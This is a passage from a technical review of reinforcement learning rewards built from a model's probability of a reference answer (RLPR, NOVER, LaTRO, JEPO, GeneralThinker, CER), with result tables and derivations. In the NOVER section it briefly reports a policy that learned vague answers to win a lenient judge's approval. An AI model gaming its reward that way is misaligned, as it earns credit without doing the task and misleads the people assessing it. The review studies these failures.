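RLPR supports its use of the mean by measuring how well it ranks responses. The researchers sampled eight responses per question from a publicly available model and had people judge which were correct. From the questions with both correct and incorrect responses, they kept 50 in mathematics and 50 general ones. For each reward, they computed the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Random scores would give an expected ROC-AUC of 0.5.

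On general questions, rules scored 0.61 and a fine-tuned verifier model scored 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put RLPR's mean token probability at about 0.90. On mathematics, the rules scored 0.95 and the verifier model 0.92, and *RLPR* reports at least a 2% improvement over the verifier. A small model can supply the probabilities. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters did better on both sets than the verifier model, which has 1.5 billion.

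The comparison partly reflects the difference between graded and 0-or-1 scores. For a check that only accepts or rejects, the ROC-AUC works out as

(1 + share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted) / 2

A score of 0.61 therefore means that the two shares differ by 22 percentage points. If the rules accepted almost no wrong answers, as other studies of such verifiers suggest, they accepted only about 22% of the right ones. This is a severe failure, but it comes mostly from ties between rejected answers, which a graded score breaks.

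ROC-AUC measures only how the reward orders the responses to a question, so it can be high even when the expected reward is far from the success rate. A group-based algorithm mostly uses this order, so a high ROC-AUC is better evidence for RLPR than any inequality between averages. But the sample is small, and the responses came from a model that had not been trained on this reward. A policy trained on it could find solutions that raise the score without improving the answer. RLPR tests for two simple shortcuts and finds almost no correlation between the reward and either the length or the entropy of a response (−0.060 and 0.059 on average).

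### RLPR's training results

In the main experiments, the researchers used about 77,000 non-mathematical questions and sampled eight responses to each. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with RLPR and with a rule-based reward, and reproduced VeriFree on Qwen using its official code. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Gemma2-2B, rules | Gemma2-2B, RLPR | Llama3.1-8B, rules | Llama3.1-8B, RLPR | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, VeriFree | Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR |
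|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 31.6 | 33.5 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| GPQA | 25.8 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 36.5 | 36.2 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| TheoremQA | 20.1 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| WebInstruct | 52.3 | 52.0 | 60.2 | 68.5 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 75.5 |
| MATH-500 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 51.9 | 54.1 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 78.0 |
| Minerva | 16.5 | 17.1 | 35.2 | 39.0 | 54.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
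| AIME 2024 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 16.3 |
| Average | 25.3 | 26.0 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 52.6 | 49.4 | 53.6 |

Before training, the averages were 19.9 for Gemma, 35.6 for Llama and 40.9 for Qwen. RLPR clearly works as a training method, but its lead over rule-based rewards is only about one point on Gemma and Qwen. The MMLU-Pro test used 1,000 questions, and that sample size alone gives each score an uncertainty of more than a point. The 3.8-point lead on Llama is more convincing, but the rule-based runs on Llama and Gemma did not filter out questions that were too easy or too hard, because doing so would have removed over 90% of the data. General Reasoner, which used a trained verifier model on Qwen, averaged 52.0.

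RLPR leads VeriFree by 4.2 points on average, but the methods differ in more than how they combine token probabilities. VeriFree keeps the reference-answer term and excludes long references, while RLPR has the clip and the filter. The ablations, all on Qwen, isolate some of these choices:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
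| Without subtraction and clip | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without the filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Replacing the mean token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer left the model worse than it was before training. This is strong evidence against that reward in RLPR's set-up, where many references are long, but weaker evidence against VeriFree, which scored 47.6 and 49.0 on the same two benchmarks. RLPR also leaves some doubt about which likelihood it tested. It defines the likelihood as the T-th root of the product of the token probabilities, but it discusses the ablation as if lowering one token's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 changed the reward tenfold, which is true only without the root.

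On mathematical training data, where rules already work well, adding RLPR's reward to the rule-based one raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8 to 48.8 but lowered the Minerva score from 50.0 to 49.0. It is therefore uncertain whether partial credit for near misses helps.

### NOVER: from perplexity to ranks

*NOVER* appeared in May 2025 and is aimed at tasks with long, free-form answers, such as explanation, translation and story writing. It starts from perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Lower is better, and a perfectly predicted text has a perplexity of 1. NOVER adds a correction for the length L of the solution in tokens:

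P(s) = exp( − log π(a*|s, q) / (T · N) ), where N = max(1, 1 + log L)

RLPR's two sets of token probabilities have ordinary perplexities of 5.4 and 3.2. For a 200-token solution, the correction lowers these to 1.31 and 1.20. The correction also favours longer solutions. A 400-token solution that gives the reference answer's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.43 scores slightly better than a 100-token solution that gives them 0.50, even though the longer solution makes the reference answer less likely.

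NOVER sorts the valid samples in each group by perplexity and rewards their rank, because the size of P(s) varies too much between questions to be used directly as a reward. For open-ended tasks, the samples in a group of eight receive 1, 7/8, 6/8 and so on down to 1/8. For tasks with objectively correct answers, the best sample receives 1 and the others receive 0.

Ranking removes any connection between the average reward and the exact-match probability, so the reward gives no bound on that probability and its average can't show whether the policy is improving. If all eight samples are valid and there are no ties, the average is 0.5625 under the first scheme and 0.125 under the second, whether the policy is always right or always wrong. Only the order within the group matters, so under the second scheme the highest-ranked of eight wrong samples can still earn the full reward.

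NOVER adds two more rewards. The first is for correct formatting, and a badly formatted sample gets a total reward of zero. The second, for efficiency, is the share of other samples that are both longer and worse by perplexity. NOVER computes the probabilities with a copy of the policy that it updates only every 100 steps, keeping 90% of the old copy each time.

Without these additions, when training used only the formatting and ranking rewards, the reasoning became very long and garbled in some runs and shrank to almost nothing in others, such as a single keyword naming the subject of the question. The full method ran for more than 200,000 steps without either failure.

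One example in the paper shows how wording can affect the score. The question is how the body eliminates excess cholesterol, and the reference answer names the "gastrohepatic cycle". The paper treats the response with a perplexity of 1.406 as clearly better than the one with 1.516. But the first response wrongly states that the small intestine turns cholesterol into bile acids, while the second correctly names the liver. The second is wrong about fibre, which increases the excretion of cholesterol. The first response also opens with nearly the same sentence as the reference answer, and that alone would make the reference answer easier to predict.

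NOVER raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score over seven datasets from 31.1% to 47.3%, compared with 38.9% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On WebInstruct, NOVER scored 36.6%, compared with 30.0% for training with a verifier model and 21.6% for training with a strict language-model judge. With a lenient judge, the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted, and its score fell to 3.8%. The experiments did not include exact match, VeriFree or RLPR, so we can't tell from them whether ranks are better than probabilities.

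Supervised fine-tuning beat NOVER on FANToM, a dataset in which some questions rest on a false premise and the right response is to point out that a character doesn't know the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.7% with fine-tuning and 23.4% with NOVER. The untrained model rarely writes such responses, and NOVER can only reinforce what the policy already samples. Like RLPR, NOVER has no term that trains the policy directly on the reference answer.

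## Log-probability rewards: a lower bound on the log of the success rate

Taking the logarithm of VeriFree's reward is another way to stop one unlikely token from ruining the score of a long answer. The log-probability reward is

log π(a*|s, q) = log c_1 + log c_2 + … + log c_T

with natural logarithms and the same token probabilities as before. It is 0 if the policy is certain to give the reference answer after the solution, and negative otherwise. For the earlier 50-token answer, whose VeriFree reward was 0.005, it is −5.3. Dividing the product by ten subtracts 2.3 from the logarithm, however small the product already was.

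Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't change how the solutions to a question rank, so unlike RLPR's mean, it can't give a higher reward to a solution that is less likely to lead to the reference answer. But it does change the differences between their rewards. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1.

### Jensen's inequality

The graph of the logarithm bends downwards, so it never rises above its tangents. For the tangent at a point m, this means

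log x ≤ log m + (x − m) / m

Let x be π(a*|s, q) and let m be its average over solutions, which is the exact-match probability. If we average both sides over solutions, the last term becomes zero and we get

E_s[ log π(a*|s, q) ] ≤ log π(a*|q)

By Jensen's inequality for the logarithm, the expected log-probability reward is at most the log of the exact-match probability. In the running example, the expected reward is 0.5 × log 0.6 + 0.5 × log 0.2 = −1.060, and the log of the exact-match probability is log 0.4 = −0.916.

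The size of the gap depends on the answer-conditioned distribution π(s|q, a*), which is the distribution of solutions given that the policy ended with a*. In the example, a* follows s1 with probability 0.3 and s2 with probability 0.1, so the answer-conditioned distribution gives s1 a probability of 0.75 and s2 a probability of 0.25. The gap is

Σ_s π(s|q) · log( π(s|q) / π(s|q, a*) )

This sum is a KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.25) = 0.144, which is the difference between −0.916 and −1.060. The difference is zero only if every solution makes the reference answer equally likely.

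Raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. Suppose the policy gives a* with probability 0.5 after both s1 and s2. The expected log-probability reward is −0.693. If those probabilities change to 0.95 and 0.2, the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.575, but the expected reward falls to −0.830, because the drop from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the logarithm more than the rise from 0.5 to 0.95 raises it. Both objectives reach their maximum when every solution leads to a* with certainty.

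The gradient has the same two terms as VeriFree's, with different weights:

E_s[ log π(a*|s, q) · ∇ log π(s|q) + ∇ log π(a*|s, q) ]

The reference-answer term now has a weight of 1 after every solution, instead of π(a*|s, q).

### LaTRO and JEPO

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*, introduced a version called LaTRO two months before the release of DeepSeek-R1. They maximise

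E_s[ log π(a*|s, q) ] − β · KL( π(s|q) ‖ π_0(s|q) )

where π_0 is a frozen copy of the model from before training. With β = 1, this is a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference answer when π_0 writes the solution and π gives the answer. Their experiments used β = 0.05 and 0.25, for which that guarantee fails. But a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective stays below the policy's own log π(a*|q) whatever the value of β.

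LaTRO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.9% to 87.6% for Phi-3.5-mini, from 47.8% to 67.3% for Mistral-7B and from 76.8% to 80.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy was on average 9.6 points higher than that of supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, which LaTRO did not use. On the multiple-choice questions of ARC-Challenge, LaTRO's average gain over the untrained models was only one point. Chen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy for both methods, which inflates the absolute scores. They did not compare LaTRO with exact-match training.

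JEPO tightens the bound. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, average the probabilities over a group of n solutions first and take the logarithm afterwards:

E[ log( (π(a*|s_1, q) + … + π(a*|s_n, q)) / n ) ]

With two solutions in the running example, the group contains s1 twice with probability 0.25, one of each with probability 0.5, and s2 twice with probability 0.25. The group averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the expected logarithm is

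0.25 × log 0.6 + 0.5 × log 0.4 + 0.25 × log 0.2 = −0.988

As the group grows, its average varies less and the bound approaches the log of the exact-match probability:

| Solutions in the group | Expected log of the group average |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.060 |
| 2 | −0.988 |
| 4 | −0.950 |
| 8 | −0.933 |
| No limit | −0.916 |

All solutions in a group share one reward, so JEPO distinguishes between them by taking the log of the group average and subtracting the log of the average without each solution. In a group with one s1 and one s2, s1 gets log 0.4 − log 0.2 = +0.69 and s2 gets log 0.4 − log 0.6 = −0.41.

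The logarithm also changes the reference-answer term, because differentiating the log of a sum weights each solution by its share of the group's total probability. In the same group, the term has weight 0.75 after s1 and 0.25 after s2. The table compares the expected gradients for the three parameters of the running example.

| Objective | s1 against s2 | a* against b, after s1 | a* against c, after s2 |
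|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Log of the exact-match probability | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| JEPO, groups of four | 0.265 | 0.278 | 0.245 |
| Log-probability reward | 0.275 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

The second row is the first divided by 0.4, so for a single question those two objectives push the policy in the same direction. The log-probability reward pushes it in a different direction, because it pushes towards a* twice as hard after s2 as after s1, whereas exact match pushes harder after s1. JEPO with groups of four lies in between.

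These are gradients of the plain bound. The training program of Tang and colleagues also divides the solution term's advantages by their standard deviation and clips them to between −1 and 1. It gives the reference-answer term an adjustable weight and adds penalties for bad formatting and for moving away from the starting model. With these changes, the program no longer follows exactly the gradient of the bound.

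In their first experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, using groups of four solutions. The baseline was reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that recognises equivalent expressions. The baseline did better on the training questions, but on the test set JEPO was about level with it at 8 billion parameters and slightly ahead at 70 billion, where JEPO reached about 70%. This is a good result for JEPO, because the baseline was trained on the same check that graded the test. The one-solution version did worse than JEPO.

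The second experiment used about 22,000 problems from the Numina collection. At least 40% of them had answers the program could not check, such as a whole inequality with its quantifiers. JEPO can learn from these problems too. It ended slightly ahead of the baseline when a language model reviewed the answers the program had rejected, but it improved more slowly when only the program scored the answers. A mixture that used JEPO only when no sample in the group passed the program's check did well on both measures.

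The baseline's accuracy on that test set rose, but the probability it gave to the reference answers did not. Tang and colleagues explain that the program accepts many forms of each answer, and the policy can move towards any of them. The log-probability reward, like exact match, gives credit only for the form in the dataset.

### Correct answers after faulty reasoning

Zhou and colleagues object to the fixed weight on the reference-answer term. In their example, a solution ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. LaTRO and JEPO would still train the policy to answer "6" after this solution, which could teach the policy to ignore its own reasoning.

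VeriFree gives the reference-answer term little weight in such cases, so its updates from that term can be much smaller than those with a fixed weight. Suppose the policy gives "6" a probability of 0.001 after the faulty solution. The term pushes the logit of "6" up by 0.999 with a fixed weight, but by only 0.001 under VeriFree. After a sound solution that gives "6" a probability of 0.99, both push it up by about 0.01. Nearly all the supervised training with a fixed weight therefore happens after bad solutions.

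That describes LaTRO and the one-solution version of JEPO, the version Zhou and colleagues analyse. In a JEPO group with one sound solution and three faulty ones like these, the faulty ones together receive about 0.3% of the weight. But the weights always add up to 1, so if all four solutions are faulty, JEPO still trains the policy to answer "6" after them. VeriFree would barely change the policy in response to such a group. The objection therefore still applies to JEPO on questions the policy nearly always gets wrong.

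Tang and colleagues found some support for it when they varied the weight of the reference-answer term. On MATH, weights between 0 and 0.01 tended to work better than larger ones. They suspect that a large weight lets the policy memorise a* regardless of the solution before it. On Numina and on proofs, a weight of about 1 worked better. A solution to a short-answer problem usually states the answer, so the policy has little left to learn once the solution is right. The solution before a proof tends to be an outline, so the policy still has to learn to write the proof.

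Zhou and colleagues also write that these methods consistently do worse than training with a verifier. JEPO's test results on MATH don't support this claim. A later comparison at Meta, with the reference-answer term at full weight, tests it more directly.

### The comparison at Meta: short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen 2.5. They compared seven methods: supervised fine-tuning on the answers without solutions, exact match, VeriFree's probability reward, the mean token probability, the log-probability, the log-probability divided by answer length, and JEPO. All the reinforcement learning methods used RLOO except JEPO, which has its own baseline. Using RLOO for nearly all of them makes the comparison cleaner than those between complete systems such as VeriFree and RLPR.

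Two of the four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), have short answers that a program can check. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, first with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely token, and then with ordinary sampling. Each group had 32 solutions, and the reinforcement learning results are averages of two runs.

| Method | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
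|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |
| Exact match | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
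| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Log-probability / length | 43.7 / 34.8 | 56.1 / 42.5 | 32.2 / 18.3 | 38.1 / 25.8 |

With greedy decoding, the reinforcement learning methods perform similarly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the probability-based rewards beat exact match, but on DeepScaleR with Qwen the two log-probability rewards score slightly below it, and several of the other leads are within the variation between runs. Giving the reference-answer term full weight did not visibly harm the most likely answers.

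With sampling, models trained with the log-probability reward score 7 to 11 points lower than those trained with VeriFree. This gap could arise even if both models reason equally well. Suppose that after solutions of a certain kind, the reference answer is x for 60% of questions and y for the other 40%, and the policy can't distinguish the two groups. The log-probability reward is highest if the policy answers x with probability 0.6 and y with probability 0.4. A sampled answer is then correct 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. VeriFree's reward is highest if the policy always answers x, which is correct 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, both policies answer x and are correct 60% of the time.

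Hedging keeps the perplexity of the reference answers low. After training with the log-probability reward, it was between 1.6 and 2.3 across the four combinations of model and dataset, compared with 2.0 to 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning, 5.9 to 15.3 after VeriFree and 8.3 to 34.9 after exact match. With Qwen on DeepScaleR, exact-match training raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. Under exact match and VeriFree, the expected reward is almost the same whether the policy gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 or zero, so the policy can become very confident in wrong answers with almost no loss of reward.

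Zhou and colleagues' objection could also explain part of the drop in sampled accuracy, because a policy trained to give the right answer after faulty reasoning would spread its probability over several answers. Measuring how often the final answer contradicts the solution before it would distinguish between the two explanations, but neither Meta paper includes that measurement.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO only with groups of four, because a reward shared by the whole group is harder to compute efficiently for larger groups. With greedy decoding, they saw no strong difference between JEPO and the plain log-probability reward, and they judged JEPO's extra complexity not worthwhile. In their sampled results, however, JEPO is ahead of the log-probability reward by 3.5 to 6.2 points in all four combinations, but behind VeriFree. This fits the table of gradients, where JEPO is between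 the log-probability reward and the log of the exact-match probability.

### Why the probability reward vanishes on long answers

The other two datasets, Alpaca and NuminaProof, have long reference answers and about 50,000 training examples each. Alpaca contains general instructions with responses, and NuminaProof contains theorems with proofs. On these datasets, VeriFree has a problem that no improvement to its estimator can solve.

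Before training, the Llama model's average log-probability per token on the NuminaProof answers was −1.29. At that average, a 200-token proof has a total log-probability of about −257, or a probability of roughly 10⁻¹¹². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a number that small to zero.

Every reward that is value-equivalent to exact match has this tiny number as its expected value. If the reward is also never negative, it can't be much larger than its average except on very rare samples, so nearly every sample gets almost nothing. The gradient shrinks too, because

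∇π(a*|q) = π(a*|q) · ∇ log π(a*|q)

Supervised fine-tuning raised the average log-probability per token to −1.11. This makes the 200-token proof about 10¹⁵ times as likely, but its probability is still only about 10⁻⁹⁷, so a reward equal to the success rate would barely change. The log-probability reward would rise from −257 to −223.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge the differences between solutions if they were not too small for the computer to represent. Even then, the probabilities of long texts often differ by many orders of magnitude, so the solution with the highest one would receive nearly all the credit. The underlying problem is using exact match as the target for a text that could be written in countless ways.

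### Solutions that shrink to almost nothing

The results on long answers match this analysis. The table shows the perplexity of the reference answers, followed by the average solution length in tokens, including formatting tags.

| Method | Llama, NuminaProof | Qwen, NuminaProof | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
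| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| Log-probability / length | 3.06 / 9 | 2.78 / 9 | 2.57 / 14 | 2.44 / 14 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |

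VeriFree left both models almost unchanged on NuminaProof. The log-probability rewards did much better, but they only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the solutions shrank to around ten tokens, which leaves room for hardly any reasoning. Without a solution, the gradient of the log-probability reward reduces to ∇ log π(a*|q), which is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, so it is unsurprising that both methods reach the same perplexity.

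Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 solutions to each of 100 questions and found that longer solutions to the same question tended to have a lower log-probability of the reference answer. Training therefore favours short solutions from the beginning. On MATH, the correlation was also negative and solutions became shorter at first, but their length recovered as training continued, which never happened with long answers.

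The Jensen gap may also push the policy toward shorter solutions. The bound is tight when all solutions make the reference answer equally likely, which is trivially true if the policy always writes the same few tokens. JEPO has a smaller gap, and its solutions stayed somewhat longer on NuminaProof but not on Alpaca, so the gap explains at most part of the shortening.

Preserving the reasoning did not help. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, or a penalty for short solutions, preserved the solutions' length but made the reference answers less likely. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried a warm start, first training the model to predict the reference answers after solutions it had written itself. Solutions then settled at roughly 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity stayed close to that of supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that a long answer may give the model enough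 room to reason internally while writing it. A proof also contains its own reasoning, so a separate solution before it may add little.

Tang and colleagues had a better result on proofs with JEPO, which gave the reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data. This held for both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. When they removed the reference-answer term, the 70-billion-parameter model learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower likelihood. They trained about ten times as long as Kwiatkowski and colleagues, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, so reasoning before a proof may help only after much more training.

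The two studies also report different results from dividing the log-probability by the answer's length. Tang and colleagues report that JEPO does not work well on proofs with this change, while Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it made little difference to the log-probability reward. For a single solution, the division only gives less weight to questions with long answers. In JEPO, however, dividing each log-probability by the length before averaging over the group replaces the probability of the answer with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the bound no longer holds.

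Both studies judged long answers only by how well the model predicted the reference text. A model could write a valid proof of its own and still score badly, so we don't know whether any of these methods improved the proofs the models write.

### GeneralThinker: dividing the reward among tokens

The log-probability reward is a single number for the whole solution, although some steps may help and others may not. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the reward with GRPO and then adjusts the credit given to individual tokens.

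The method gives more credit to tokens that become more likely when the reference answer is known. It adds the reference answer to the policy's prompt, alongside the question, and computes the probability of each token in the solution the policy has already written. It then divides this by the probability that the frozen starting model gives the same token without the answer in its prompt.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect this to work. For the true answer-conditioned distribution,

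log( π(s|q, a*) / π(s|q) ) = log π(a*|s, q) − log π(a*|q)

The right-hand side is the log-probability reward minus a constant for the question. The left-hand side is a sum with one term per token of the solution, so these terms divide the reward exactly among the tokens, up to that constant. GeneralThinker only approximates these terms, because a model that sees the answer in its prompt may not match the answer-conditioned distribution, and because the comparison uses the starting model instead of the current policy. Piao and Park acknowledge that the signal may also pick up superficial cues, such as words that give the answer away.

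GeneralThinker standardises the token scores within each solution, clips extreme values, and lets the scores change a token's advantage by at most 10%, so they can't change its sign. Because the reward is detached from the gradient, the update has no reference-answer term and avoids the problem that Zhou and colleagues describe. The expected update is also not the gradient of the Jensen bound.

The main experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 21,000 questions. The scores are average percentages over seven mathematics and science benchmarks and four general ones.

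| Method | Mathematics and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| 0-or-1 reward | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| With token credit, no limits | 31.9 | 34.3 |
| GeneralThinker | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-probability reward alone matched the 0-or-1 reward on mathematics and science and beat it by 1.8 points on the general benchmarks. Unlimited token-level credit made training unstable and removed that advantage.

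The full method's gain is less secure than it looks from the averages. More than half of its 2.5-point lead in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, where 10 points amount to four questions out of 40. Another large gain is on GPQA, from 15.4% to 20.5%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among its four options, so the model may just have become better at giving its answer in the required format.

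The result also depends on the strength of the adjustment. Piao and Park tried maximum changes of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% on the same benchmarks. At every strength except 10%, the general average was between 34.0 and 35.0, below the 36.4 achieved with the log-probability reward without token-level credit. They also trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which improved on their starting points, but they did not report results for the log-probability reward alone at those sizes.

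## Conditional Expectation Reward: definition and proofs

CER, which Xiao and colleagues posted in March 2026, scores the answer that the policy wrote, whereas the probability-based rewards described so far score only the solution before it. Two samples with the same answer get the same CER reward, even if their solutions differ.

### From an answer back to its solutions

If the policy has answered a, the reward is

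ρ(a, a*) = Σ_s' π(s'|q, a) · π(a*|s', q)

CER is thus VeriFree's reward, π(a*|s', q), averaged over the answer-conditioned distribution π(s'|q, a), which covers all the solutions that could have led to a. The prime indicates that s' can be any of these solutions, not just the one the policy wrote.

The same definition works as a procedure:

1. Take the answer a and set aside the solution that came before it.
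2. Draw a solution from those that can lead to a, picking each one as often as the policy reaches a through it.
3. Draw a new answer after that solution.

CER is the probability that the new answer is a*.

Suppose the policy responds 1,000 times to the question in the running example, and the counts match the probabilities exactly. For each answer, the table shows which solutions came before it and how many of the redrawn answers are a*.

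| Answer | Responses | After s1 | After s2 | Redrawn answers equal to a* | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a* | 400 | 300 | 100 | 300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2 = 200 | 0.5 |
| b | 200 | 200 | 0 | 200 × 0.6 = 120 | 0.6 |
| c | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 × 0.2 = 80 | 0.2 |

The policy gave the reference answer 400 times before the redraw and 200 + 120 + 80 = 400 times after it, so the average CER is 0.4, which equals the exact-match probability.

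The wrong answer b gets the highest reward because it only follows s1, the solution that more often leads to a*, whereas a* sometimes follows s2. An answer a scores well if the solutions that lead to it also often lead to the reference answer a*. The formula doesn't compare a with a* as strings, numbers or sentences.

This suggests a different explanation for the scores on the question about multiples of 7 that end in 3. Xiao and colleagues report a CER of 0.752 for the correct answer 14, 0.313 for 13 and 0.00004 for 94, and they attribute 13's score to its closeness to 14. Shared solutions are a more likely cause. The multiples are 63, 133, 203 and so on up to 973, or 63 + 70k with k running from 0 to 13. There are 14 of them, but a policy that has worked out that k stops at 13 could easily answer 13. Numerically distant answers could be linked just as closely, for instance if the policy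 sometimes drops a minus sign.

### Proof of value equivalence

The proof that CER always has the same average as exact match takes four lines:

E[ρ(a, a*)] = Σ_a π(a|q) · Σ_s' π(s'|q, a) · π(a*|s', q)

= Σ_s' π(a*|s', q) · Σ_a π(a|q) · π(s'|q, a)

= Σ_s' π(a*|s', q) · π(s'|q)

= π(a*|q)

The first line weights each answer's reward by the answer's probability. The second line swaps the two sums. In its inner sum, π(a|q) · π(s'|q, a) is the probability of writing s' and then a. Summing this over all answers leaves the probability of s', which gives the third line. That line is VeriFree's expected reward, so it equals the exact-match probability.

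Like the derivation of VeriFree, the proof works for every policy, so CER is value-equivalent to exact match, provided the same policy supplies both the answers and the answer-conditioned distribution. Suppose the policy changes so that it always writes s1, but the training program keeps using the rewards in the table. The policy then answers a* with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4, so the average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, whereas exact match would give 0.6.

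Value equivalence limits what a wrong answer can earn. Each answer contributes π(a|q) · ρ(a, a*) to an average of π(a*|q), and no contribution is negative, so

ρ(a, a*) ≤ π(a*|q) / π(a|q)

If the policy gives some wrong answer 90% of the time and the reference answer 1% of the time, the reward for the wrong answer is at most 0.011. A policy therefore can't keep getting a high reward by repeating one wrong answer, as it can when a language-model judge keeps accepting the same mistake.

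The limit applies to paraphrases too. Of the 16 answers to "Is quantum physics deterministic?", only two exactly matched the reference answer, "No". CER also gave the paraphrases positive rewards, but if the policy's true rate of answering exactly "No" is close to two in 16, the average CER on this question is only about 0.125. Like VeriFree's average reward, it can't exceed the probability of a semantically correct answer, and here it is far below that probability.

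Xiao and colleagues say that the rewards for this question fall from the top of the list of answers to the bottom. "No, quantum physics is not deterministic" is first, one place above the two copies of the reference answer, "No", so an answer other than the reference seems to have scored highest in a real training run as well. That answer was correct, so the ranking did no harm here. The last answer, a longer sentence about "the probabilistic nature of its states", is also correct.

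Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores to sparsity, meaning that few of the sampled solutions make those answers likely. But the weights in the average always add up to 1, so concentrating them on a few solutions doesn't by itself lower the reward. In the running example, b depends on a single solution and scores highest. A more likely explanation is that solutions that tend to end in a long explanatory sentence less often end in the single word "No".

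### Redrawing more than once

Statisticians have used the same two-step redraw, called data augmentation, since the 1980s. *The data augmentation algorithm* (Roy, Khare and Hobert, 2024) reviews its uses for sampling from distributions that are hard to sample from directly. The algorithm draws a hidden variable given the current value of the quantity of interest, then draws a new value of that quantity given the hidden variable. In CER, the answer is the quantity of interest and the solution is the hidden variable.

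Their proof that the redraw preserves the distribution gives another way to see value equivalence. The probability of starting with answer a and redrawing a' is

Σ_s π(s|q) · π(a|s, q) · π(a'|s, q)

Swapping a and a' leaves this sum unchanged, so the redraw changes as many responses from a to a' as from a' to a. In the 1,000 responses, 120 change from b to a* and 120 from a* to b, while 80 change from c to a* and 80 from a* to c. The redraw changes individual answers but not the number of responses with each answer. The average CER would therefore equal the exact-match probability whichever string the dataset had as its reference.

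The argument also applies to more than one redraw. The table shows the probability of ending at a* after different numbers of redraws in the running example.

| Redraws | Starting from a* | Starting from b | Starting from c | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 1 (CER) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.014 |
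| No limit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

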